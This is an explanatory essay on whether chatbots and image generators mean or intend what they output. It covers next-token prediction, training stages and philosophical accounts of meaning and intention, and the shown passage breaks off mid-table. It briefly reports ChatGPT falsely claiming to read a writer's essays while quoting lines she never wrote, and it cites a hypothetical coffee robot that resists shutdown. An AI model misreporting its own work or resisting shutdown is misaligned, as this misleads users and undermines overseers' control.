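# Generative models as probability distributions: what training to predict likely outputs shows about intent

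## The question, and how these systems produce an output

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound resembling the examples it was trained on. The best known are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and image generators, which turn a written description into a picture. To train one, engineers adjust the model until it gives high probability to material like that in an enormous collection of existing text or pictures. The model then produces something new by drawing from those probabilities. Most commercial systems also go through further training that makes highly rated outputs more likely.

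Philosophers, linguists and engineers disagree about whether a generative model can mean anything by what it produces. For example, a user asks a chatbot, "What is the capital of Spain?" and it answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, borrow this example from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever to separate two questions. The first is whether the answer is an English sentence with its ordinary meaning, and the second is whether the chatbot itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Stone and Stojnić answer yes to the first and set the second aside. The second is harder, and people usually think they have settled it when they remark that a chatbot only predicts likely words.

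### Two conclusions from one fact

Some people infer from the remark that nobody is speaking. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes this argument in a passage in Longreads' *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024). He says that language is a system of communication, that it "requires an intention to communicate", and that ChatGPT has no more such intention than a phone's auto-complete. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that the words have even a literal meaning.

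Others, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the computer scientists behind modern neural networks, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Hinton accepts the word "autocomplete" but argues that doing it really well requires understanding the text, so by training a system to predict very well "you're actually forcing it to understand". The blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) quotes this remark and disputes it.

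Chiang is talking about an intention to communicate and Hinton about understanding, so their conclusions do not quite contradict each other. An actor who tests a microphone with the sentence about Madrid understands it but is not telling anyone about Spain. So even if Hinton is right that a system understood the question, it takes a further argument to show that it meant the answer.

Public argument tends to conflate the two. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports a March 2025 debate in which the linguist Emily Bender argued that a chatbot makes sense only because the people reading it are making sense of it. Her opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, argued that understanding is in the eye of the beholder, and that people judge it by interacting with the system and seeing how deep it can go. Both positions depend a good deal on the person reading, and leave largely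 open what happens in the machine between the question and the answer.

### From a question to an answer

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, with the probabilities adding up to one, and this one is called the next-token distribution. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be".

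Suppose that after the question about Spain the distribution gives 0.90 to "Madrid", 0.07 to "The", and spreads the remaining 0.03 over all other tokens, including "Barcelona". The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. If it draws "Madrid", it adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, which yields a new distribution, probably with "is" near the top. The program repeats these steps, adding "is", "the", "capital", "of" and "Spain", until it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. If it had drawn "The" first, the answer might have been "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which is also correct. The 0.90 is therefore the probability that the next token is "Madrid", and it does not measure how strongly the chatbot believes something about Spain.

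The program that computes the distribution is a neural network, a very large set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome on. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer also mixes information between positions in the text, so the word "Spain" in the question can affect the numbers at the point where the answer begins.

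Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so a question about Spain produces different activations from a question about Portugal. If anything in the network corresponds to an intention to tell this user about Madrid on this occasion, the activations are a natural place to look for it.

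Training sets a model's weights by trial and correction, to make a quantity called the training objective smaller or larger. In a language model's first stage of training, the objective measures how badly the model's probabilities matched the token that came next in existing text. An automatic procedure computes this error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over a huge number of examples, without an engineer writing rules about particular subjects such as capitals.

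The objective is distinct from the learned mechanism, which is the computation the trained model carries out. A much older kind of language model, a table recording how often each word follows the previous two, also has the sole job of predicting the next word. Given "capital of", the table predicts whichever country most often follows those words in its source text. It can't use the user's question about Spain, which lies too far back. A modern network with the same job produces "Spain", so its mechanism must be different, even though "it predicts the next word" describes both models equally well.

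In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares AI training to evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a mathematics problem is thinking about the mathematics. This seems right as a warning against inferring how a system works from the objective that shaped it. Alexander also holds that at the level of world-models and thought processes, people and AI systems both do something that looks like "good, normal thinking". The comparison with evolution cannot establish that by itself, because it is equally consistent with the network doing something quite unlike human thinking.

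### From pretraining to a chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model is trained only to predict existing text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. Millière and Buckner describe the resulting base model as a completion engine that is good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation.

For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper installed GPT-2, a small and now very old base model, on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". Instead of giving a name, the model continued the text as if it were the middle of a sentence in a history book, about an invented politician who had resigned under fire. When she added a request for an answer in iambic pentameter, the continuation turned into a letter by a Mrs. Taylor. Piper concedes that GPT-2 is a weak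 predictor, and her trial does not show that base models never answer questions. Quiz books put answers after questions, so an answer is the likely continuation of text laid out like a quiz, and a strong base model given the capital of Spain as a quiz question may well produce "Madrid".

The second stage turns the base model into something people can use. Engineers usually begin by training it on a curated set of requests with suitable responses, which teaches it the format and manners of a conversation. They then use reward training, in which the model produces answers, the answers are rated, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. The ratings may come from a person, a second model fitted to people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. After this, the model reliably answers "What is the capital of Spain?" in the voice of a helpful assistant.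 That assistant is a character in the sense that it is the speaker the text portrays. Whether the character and the network are the same thing will matter a good deal.

Piper concludes that chatbots are not simply next-token predictors, and that almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after pretraining. A reader of The Argument replied in a comment that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, that later training merely shifts the distribution, and that almost all the information was already in the base model. Neither measures how much each stage contributes, but both are partly right about the word "predictor". The reader is right that a chatbot still produces its answer by computing a next-token distribution and sampling from it. But after reward training, it is a stretch to call the probabilities predictions, because they are no longer estimates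 of how existing text would continue and also reflect which answers earned good ratings.

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, engineers add random noise to existing pictures and adjust a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided by the user's written description. The whole picture changes at each step, whereas text is built up from a first word. The starting noise is random, and different noise gives a different picture for the same description. English vocabulary and grammar determine what "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means, but no comparable code determines what, if anything, a picture of a harbour at dusk asserts.

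### What the sentence means and what the speaker means

Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who wants to remind a child about a test at school and types "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The message goes to a nurse by mistake. The nurse has a patient due for a procedure at that time and carries it out.

The doctor meant to give a reminder about a school test. This is the speaker meaning, or what someone means by producing a sentence on an occasion. But in that setting, the message the nurse read was an instruction about a medical test. This is the sentence meaning, or what a sentence says in its language and context. If the doctor later complains, the nurse can fairly reply that they were following instructions. The doctor said something without meaning it, and as Stone and Stojnić put it, it would be bizarre to insist that the nurse was under an illusion of meaning.

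The case is good evidence that the two kinds of meaning can differ. It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots, because the doctor did intend to communicate, though with someone else and about something else. People who deny that chatbots have intentions deny that there is even a misdirected one behind the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object to the comparison on this point, because they think only a speaker's intentions can select one of the many interpretations that a string of words could have. Stone and Stojnić reply that the social conventions of a language, together with the mechanical side of language production, can select an interpretation without a matching intention.

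The distinction is useful even before that dispute is settled. If the chatbot had answered "Barcelona", most users would call the answer false, and they would need only the sentence meaning and an atlas to do so. Likewise, the truth of the Madrid answer is no evidence that the chatbot meant it. On the usual philosophical account, speaker meaning requires a communicative intention, roughly an intention to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that very intention. But even if the chatbot meant nothing, it doesn't follow that the user has read nothing meaningful, unless one adds Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise about intentions.

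### An order for judging such claims

Millière and Buckner divide the evidence about language models into what is available before training (the network's design, the objective and the data) and what is available only from the trained model (its behaviour and its internal workings). In the remarks above, Chiang and Hinton both move from a description of the task to a conclusion about the trained system. This section goes through the stages in between in order.

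1. Settle what the claim is. "The answer is true", "the chatbot understood the question" and "the chatbot meant to inform the user" need different evidence, and people slide from one to another within a paragraph.
2. Work out what the training fixes. Pretraining and reward training push the model towards different things, and each leaves a good deal open about the mechanism.
3. Check whether the argument goes through. Getting from "engineers trained it to predict text" to "it intends nothing", or to "it must understand", takes a further premise. Once someone has written that premise down, one can try it on cases where the answer is already known, such as the human brain and its evolutionary history.
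4. Look at what researchers find inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether some piece of information can be read from the activations, for instance which country the user asked about. Finding it there does not show that the model uses it. For that, researchers make an intervention: they change the activations, say from those typical of Spain to those typical of France, and see whether the answer changes to Paris.
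5. Ask whose intent it would be. A display at a railway station also shows sentences that nobody typed that morning, but its designers decided what information it should convey and in what words. As Stone and Stojnić point out, the engineers behind a chatbot make no such decision about any particular sentence. That leaves the network, the character it portrays, the company that trained and released it, and the user who asked.

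## Stating the claim: what it would be for a system to mean something

The easier of the two questions about the Madrid answer is whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything. Literary critics were arguing about sentences without authors long before chatbots existed.

### A poem written by waves

In "Against Theory" (1982), the literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued that the meaning of a text is what its author intended. In their central example, which *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory* retells, someone walking on a beach finds squiggles in the sand that spell out a stanza of Wordsworth. Suppose the walker realises that a wave left them there. Either some author is responsible, perhaps a spirit living in the sea, or the marks are an accident. If they are an accident, Knapp and Michaels think, they only look like words.

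In a sequel, Knapp and Michaels also deny that following the rules of English makes marks English words. They hold that no test of which text one is reading, including the rules of a language, works independently of an author's intention.

People who think chatbots produce real sentences mostly agree that marks left by a wave are not words, even if they look like words. Stone and Stojnić say this about marks that happen to spell "Spain". In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say the same about a sentence that the wind blows into the sand, but for a different reason. Wind or waves would have left the same marks if nobody had ever spoken English, so nothing connects the marks to the English words they resemble. A chatbot would not have produced "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in a world without English, because it learned from what English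 speakers wrote. The beach example therefore can't settle whether chatbots produce real sentences, since a wave lacks both an author and a connection to the language, while a chatbot has the connection whether or not it counts as an author.

### The case that the words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply the older view to language models. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models lack these. If both premises are true, the answer about Madrid has no literal meaning.

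Hattiangadi and Schoubye first support the premise about intentions with an example of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and her listeners naturally take her to be talking about that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, the interpretation that listeners find most natural doesn't settle what the word means, and Sita's intention seems to settle it instead. They add a variation in which Sita can't tell which kind of bat it is. It would be odd for her to say flatly that a bat is stuck in the window, apparently because she has to mean one kind or the other.

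Not every word is ambiguous in this way, so they need a more general argument. Marks and sounds get their meaning only from conventions, but there are many possible sets of conventions, and a speaker has to latch on to one. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and can be about the back of a car in British English. Sita's intention determines which English she is speaking, but she can't make words mean whatever she likes. In Toronto, she can't expect anyone to recognise that she means the car.

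Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, which a speaker need not be able to put into words. This allows for small children, who speak perfectly well without any idea of what a convention is. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat. If a belief containing the concept of the animal leads her to speak, that is enough for her to intend the animal.

They then argue that a language model lacks even this. Its tokens often don't match word boundaries. The same network design can learn from proteins or brain scans, so nothing marks the model's numbers as standing for language. The word "bat" enters the network as the same code whether it means the animal or the cricket bat.

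The last of these points is true only of the word's initial representation, since the network's layers then mix in information from the words around it. Stone and Stojnić explain that training moves the representation of "racket" in one direction when it occurs near "tennis" and "serve", and in another when it occurs near "din" and "banging", because this improves the predictions. They cite studies in which researchers found that language models encode fine-grained word senses. So the model represents the two kinds of bat differently, though that doesn't amount to an intention. The point about proteins also proves less than it seems to, because nerve cells fire in much the same way whether a signal began in the eye or the ear, and people still know whether they are seeing or hearing.

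Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people learn things from chatbots. On their view, a reader pretends that a competent speaker produced the words and so gives the words "ersatz meaning", much as someone might read a sentence into an ant's trail. In the Madrid answer, "capital" could mean a seat of government or a sum of money. The user chooses the first meaning because only that reading answers the question, and so ends up with a true belief. An answer of "Barcelona" would be false on its most natural interpretation. In practice, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can therefore criticise chatbots for most of the mistakes that other people would.

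### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić set out the problem as three claims, each of which has something going for it:

1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

At least one of these claims must be rejected. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the output is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, from whom the Madrid example comes, hold that ChatGPT has communicative intentions, along with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what such an intention would be in a system like ChatGPT. They deny that words need an intention behind them to be meaningful, even when a person produces them.

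Their argument starts from how people talk. In psychologists' models of speech, a speaker's thought activates an entry in a mental dictionary. The activation spreads to related entries, and the most active one determines which word the speaker says. Sometimes the wrong entry is the most active, and a person trying to say "racket" says "tennis bat". Stone and Stojnić imagine someone who means to say that cats belong to the family felidae but says, "Rats belong to the family felidae." This person would lose the point in a trivia contest. The sentence is false, so it has a meaning, even though the speaker never intended to use the word "rats".

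According to Stone and Stojnić, a word is the word it is because of the entry the speaker's mind selects and the history that links this entry, through other speakers, to the person who coined the word. A trained network also selects among learned items that trace back to human usage, so on this account it too produces English words, with their conventional meanings. Stone and Stojnić compare the network to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program does not intend to follow the rules.

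The selection account also fits the case of Sita's bat. Her thought about the animal activated the entry for the animal, so she used that word, and what she said is false. The case therefore gives no reason to prefer the intention account. The slip about rats favors the selection account, because the speaker's intention differs from the selected word, and the meaning goes with the selected word.

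But the slip, like the doctor's misdirected message, comes from someone who intends to communicate, so it doesn't show that words would keep their meaning without any intentions. The chess program is closer to the example Stone and Stojnić need, although its programmers did intend it to play chess.

Pronouns are harder, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye show with the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If only the speaker's intention can settle this, and a chatbot has no intentions, then nothing settles what the chatbot has said.

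Stone and Stojnić reply that the rules of a language do more to determine meaning than people suppose. They discuss an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, even though Thatcher is a woman, has just been mentioned, and would make perfect sense. The parallel between the two halves of the sentence forces them to read "her" as Reagan. Even if the speaker immediately explains that they meant Thatcher, the sentence still sounds like a mistake. So in this construction, a rule overrides both good sense and the speaker's intention.

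That is good evidence that intentions do not always settle what a pronoun refers to, but weaker evidence that rules always do. On Stone and Stojnić's theory, a passage with several readings has several underlying structures, each of which fixes what its pronouns refer to. Something in the network's computation would still have to determine which structure a chatbot produced. The Madrid answer is a much easier case because it contains no pronouns and the user's question makes it clear which sense of "capital" is relevant.

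### Borrowing meaning from other speakers

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen (2024) use a well-established theory of names to argue that a chatbot's words may refer to things. Suppose a student who has never heard of the mathematician Peano reads on an unreliable website that he proved arithmetic to be incomplete, and repeats this to a teacher. The statement is false, because Gödel was the one who proved this, but it is still about Peano. The student knows nothing true about Peano and can refer to him only because other people already use the name for him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model may be in the same position, because it learned from text full of names with a history of use, and that history may be enough for its own words to refer.

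Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that history alone cannot determine what a word refers to. The word "water" traces back to H2O, which explains why it doesn't refer to a look-alike liquid on another planet. But every encounter with water is also an encounter with oxygen, so the word's history leads back to oxygen too, and "water" does not refer to oxygen. Relying on chemists doesn't solve the problem, because they use "water" more strictly in some experiments than in others. Similarly, the history of the name "Madrid" leads back to both the city and the ground it stands on.

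This is a gap in any theory that relies on history alone, but it affects human speakers equally. Something evidently makes "water" refer to H2O when English speakers use it. Whatever that is, a model that learned the word from them might inherit its reference. So the main disagreement is about whether anyone can borrow a word's reference without intending to.

The philosopher Saul Kripke, who did much to establish this theory of names, thought not. As Ostertag points out, Kripke required that a person who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as whoever they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when they use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on the same example.

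However, the aardvark's owner has decided to give the name to something new. The example shows that such a decision can break the link to the emperor, but not that keeping the link also requires an intention. Nothing suggests that a chatbot has given the name "Madrid" to anything new. Mandelkern and Linzen say that any intention required here would have to be very slight, and that most people could not put it into words. They admit that they have no clear argument that language models can have it.

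### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a simpler case of borrowed meaning, the photocopier. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the copy is still about Shakespeare. They call this derivative meaning because it depends on the meaning an author gave the original.

A chatbot often produces sentences that appear nowhere in its training text, so it can't just be copying them. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from a large body of text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would judge the sentence as a whole meaningless because the words came together by chance. A language model differs because it produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.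 They argue that this dependence allows a new sentence to have derivative meaning as a whole.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a thought experiment about a community that writes exactly the same strings of letters as English speakers but means something wildly different by them. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same weights and the same output, so they argue that the model responds to statistics and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make identical copies in the two communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. The same marks would mean different things in the two communities, depending on who wrote the originals. The thought experiment shows that the weights alone don't fix the meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald never claimed that they do.

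New names are a problem for their account of copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name, and state true facts under that name. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so the model had no earlier use to copy.

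Lederman and Mahowald look for a person whose intentions could link the name to its bearer, and find problems with each candidate. If the link depended on the user's intentions, the name would refer to nobody if a random process had happened to generate the same request, which seems wrong to them. If a reader's intentions were enough, too much would count as language. Suppose frogs evolved a croak that sounds like "rain" and gave it only before wet nights. A listener could use it to forecast the weather, but the frogs would not be speaking English. On the standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it for someone. If the model had such an intention, the puzzle would be solved, and Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that language models have intentions.

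Stone and Stojnić answer with a human case. A friend plays the same game and gives the same facts, but is confused about French history and was trying to describe a different politician, Paul Barras. They argue that the text is still about Robespierre, whatever the friend had in mind.

This seems right once the facts are on the page, since they identify one man. But GPT-4 produced the name first. If it had stopped after "Marion Starlight", there would have been no description, and the name could have referred to Robespierre only if something in the model's activations already picked him out. The Madrid answer doesn't have this problem, because "Madrid" and "Spain" are old names for well-known places. The case that this sentence has its ordinary English meaning is strong, and none of the arguments for it depend on the chatbot intending anything.

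### Grice on meaning something by a sentence

Whether the chatbot means what the sentence says is a separate matter. The standard starting point is "Meaning" (1957), an article by the philosopher Paul Grice. In the form Grice later gave it, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends three things:

1. that an audience respond in a certain way, for example by coming to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain;
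2. that the audience recognise that the speaker intends this;
3. that the audience respond at least partly because of that recognition.

Grice's examples show why meaning something takes more than intending to produce a belief. A man leaves somebody else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He hopes the detective will not notice his intention, and nobody would say that he told the detective anything. Herod has the head of John the Baptist brought to Salome on a plate. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but the head would convince her anyway. By contrast, when a speaker tells someone about Madrid, the listener believes it partly because the speaker evidently wants to inform them.

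To satisfy Grice's conditions, a chatbot would have to represent the user as someone with beliefs, and that representation would have to affect its output. If a user says they have just looked up the capital of Spain and only want to know how to pronounce its name, a system that aims to change what users believe has no reason to tell them that the capital is Madrid. Leaving that out would be evidence of such an aim but not proof, since the model could also have learned from human conversations that people seldom repeat what they have just been told.

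Critics have long thought Grice's conditions too demanding, because young children seem to tell people things before they can intend for a listener to recognize their intentions. The implicit attitudes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe may ease this worry, and whatever makes the conditions easier for children to meet may also make them easier for machines.

Grice describes what a communicative intention is about and assumes that intentions exist. Judging whether a machine means something also requires knowing what it is to have an intention, and philosophers disagree about this.

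### Reasons, plans and patterns

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person acts for a reason when two states cause the action: a desire or other favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe that flipping it will give light. The two states must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on the rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens and the rope slips. His desire and belief caused this, but he did not let go intentionally.

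In the Madrid example, this requires the model to have a desire to inform the user and a belief that the sentence will do so. Containing the information that Madrid is the capital isn't enough, since an atlas contains it too. Researchers would need to find two states in the model that they could change separately. Changing what the model represents about Spain should alter this answer and a few related ones, while changing a desire to inform should alter its answers on every subject, perhaps making them evasive even though the information stayed intact.

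Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if one can ask "Why?" about it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully reply, "I wasn't aware I was doing that," but it does apply if the answer is "no particular reason". Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a house. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can say he is working the pump, and if asked why he is doing that, he can say he is poisoning the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action, and the man knows what he is doing without having to watch himself.

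If someone asks a chatbot why it said "Madrid", it will readily give a reason, but that reason can be suitable whether or not it led to the answer. Stone and Stojnić discuss a case from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. When she asked how it would know which were best, it answered that it would read them as an editor would. When she later asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading every word. It had not retrieved the essays, and it quoted lines she had never written.

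People also give mistaken accounts of their reasons, so a false account doesn't prove that there was no reason, but the account alone is poor evidence. To meet Anscombe's condition, the reasons a chatbot gives would have to depend on the process that produced its answer. Researchers could test this by altering that process and checking whether the stated reason changes to match.

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. A person can want to spend the evening at home and also want to go out, but can't sensibly intend both. Once an intention settles the matter, the person looks for ways to carry it out, rules out conflicting options, and doesn't reopen the question without a reason. As Stone and Stojnić note, this commitment can make someone miss a better opportunity.

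A one-line answer leaves little room for a plan, but researchers could still look for a small commitment. In the earlier example, the chatbot might begin its answer with "Madrid" or "The" and give the same information either way. An experimenter could also force the answer to begin with "Barcelona". If the model continued "is a large city, but the capital is Madrid", it would seem to have been committed to giving the right answer from the start. But the question is still in the text, so the model may just compute a suitable continuation anew at each token. To find a commitment in Bratman's sense, researchers would have to find a state that forms early, lasts, and constrains the later words.

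Daniel Dennett's "Intentional Systems" (1971) describes the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. A chess player does this when expecting a chess computer to protect its queen, without knowing anything about its circuits. If such predictions are reliably good, then on Dennett's view the system has those beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them.

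Lederman and Mahowald make this more exact. They ask how accurate the predictions are, how wide a range of situations they cover, and how easy they are to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground gives no independent way to tell when the apple wants this. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but we can predict its replies, including its blunders, better from its simple rules than from supposed beliefs. They argue that a large language model is different because a full explanation in terms of its weights would be far too hard to use. If a model is told that someone called Lu is a professor of French history, it will write that Lu reads French and holds office hours. This is much easier to predict by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor than by calculating with billions of weights.

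The Madrid answer alone would not pass this test, because we could predict it just as well from a list of countries and capitals. The evidence would have to come from many conversations. For example, we could test whether assuming a wish to inform lets us predict what the chatbot does when a user asks for a hint instead of the answer. Even then, we could explain the behavior equally simply by saying that the model continues the text as a helpful assistant would. This explanation makes nearly the same predictions, but it attributes the wish to inform to the assistant in the text and leaves open whether the network wants anything.

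### A definition for artificial agents

Researchers in AI have tried to state the conditions precisely enough to test. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the outcomes an agent intends as those that, if guaranteed anyway, would make its action pointless. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow, but she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

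In its simplest form, the definition compares the action an agent took with some alternative. The agent intended an outcome if the alternative would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

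Ward and colleagues refine this in two ways. First, they allow for a set of outcomes that together make the alternative as good. Alice, for example, gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and no one of these would be enough by itself. The set must be as small as possible, or it would include the newsletter she gets for donating. Second, whether an agent intentionally causes an outcome depends on the circumstances. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield after picking a direction at random, the spy didn't intentionally cause that.

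Put together, an agent taking action *a* intended to cause outcomes *o* in circumstances *e* if there is a set of outcomes *y* that includes *o*, and a set of circumstances *w* that includes *e*, such that:

1. *y* comes about in *w*;
2. guaranteeing that another action *a′* would also cause *y* in *w* would make *a′* just as good as *a*;
3. no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would do the same.

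In the Madrid example, *a* is giving the answer, *a′* is staying silent, and the outcome is that a user who didn't know the capital comes to believe it is Madrid. Two systems could print the same sentence but differ in whether they intend this belief. The first assigns a value of 1 to the user's having the belief and 0 to anything else, so answering is worth 1 and silence is worth 0. If the user were guaranteed to form the belief anyway, silence would also be worth 1, so this system intended the belief. The second assigns 1 to the appearance of a correct sentence in the reply, whatever the user thinks. Guaranteeing the belief leaves silence at 0, so for this system the user's belief is only a side effect.

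The definition covers intermediate steps as well as final goals. If a robot can fetch coffee only by getting the beans and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off first, it intends those steps too. But the man with the handkerchief intends to make someone believe something and does not tell them so. A system could likewise meet the definition and still not mean anything in Grice's sense.

Nobody can directly observe what a real chatbot values or how it represents the consequences of its answers, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition based on behaviour. They prove that it agrees with the first if the agent is robustly optimal, which means roughly that it keeps choosing the best action when conditions change. An experimenter might tell a chatbot that the user will see the name of the capital on the screen whatever it replies, and check whether it still gives the answer. But a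 chatbot that still answered might have misunderstood or might not be optimal, so the result would be hard to interpret without knowing more about the system.

The table applies each account to the chatbot's answer. Grice's row concerns what the intention is about, and the other rows concern what it is to have an intention.

| Account | What would have to be true of the Madrid answer | Evidence that would support it | Could facts about training settle it? |
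|---|---|---|---|
| Grice | The system intends the user to believe that Madrid is the capital, to recognise this intention, and to believe it partly for that reason | The answer depends on what the model represents about this user's beliefs and trust | No. A model might learn to predict informative text with or without representing a reader |
| Davidson | A desire to inform the user and a belief that this sentence will do so together cause the answer, in the right way | Two internal states that researchers can change separately, each with its own effect on answers | No. Training can favour the outputs such a desire would produce without producing the desire |
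| Anscombe | "Why did you say Madrid?" asks for a reason the system really had, and it knew what it was doing | Stated reasons that change when researchers change the process behind the answer | No. Human text is full of reasons, so a model will learn to produce them either way |
| Bratman | The system settles on telling the user about Madrid, and this constrains the words that follow | A state that forms early, lasts, and rules out conflicting continuations | No. The network's design shows where such a state could be, but not whether there is one |
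| Dennett | A wish to inform explains this answer and many others better than its rivals do | Successful predictions across many different conversations | Only if they supply a rival explanation that is as accurate and as easy to use |
| Ward and colleagues | Silence would have been as good for the system if the user had come to believe it anyway | Changed behaviour when something else guarantees the belief | Only if one also assumes that the trained model values what its training objective measured |

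Suppose a chatbot fits its answers to what each user needs, over thousands of conversations, but works out each token afresh and carries no commitment from one to the next. Dennett could say that it intends to inform people, but Bratman could not. Two people who know everything about how the chatbot was built and how it works might therefore still disagree about whether it has intentions, because they have different accounts of intention in mind.

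## What next-word training fixes and what it leaves open

Pretraining pushes a model towards one particular set of probabilities, which can be derived in a few lines of mathematics. Most arguments about what a next-word predictor can or cannot mean rely on some version of this derivation, often a mistaken one.

### Single tokens and whole texts

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

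*P*(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × *P*(*x*₃ | *x*₁ *x*₂) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose a chatbot begins its answer to the question about Spain with "Madrid" with probability 0.90, and follows "Madrid" with "is" with probability 0.60. The probability that its answer begins "Madrid is" is then 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. The equation holds for every probability distribution over sequences, of words or anything else, because it only applies the definition of conditional probability repeatedly.

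Conversely, anyone who knew the probability of every whole text could recover the next-token probabilities by adding and dividing. After "The capital of Spain is", the probability of "an" is the combined probability of all continuations that start with it, such as "an hour from Toledo" and "an old city". Writers choose "an" because of the word that follows, so a model that gives "an" the right probability has also got something right about later words.

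A next-token distribution and a distribution over whole documents are therefore two ways of writing down the same thing. Saying that a language model only predicts the next token sounds more modest than saying that it gives a probability to every possible document, but both are true of any such model.

### The loss, and where it is smallest

Pretraining scores the model's prediction of each token in existing text. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6, so confident mistakes get the highest scores. The average score is the cross-entropy loss, measured here in nats.

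Suppose that in the training text, "The capital of Spain is" continues with "Madrid" 90% of the time, "a" 6% (as in "a city of three million"), and "Barcelona" 4%, because some people get it wrong. A half-trained model would give these words somewhat different probabilities.

| Next token | Share in the data | Model's probability | Loss when it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
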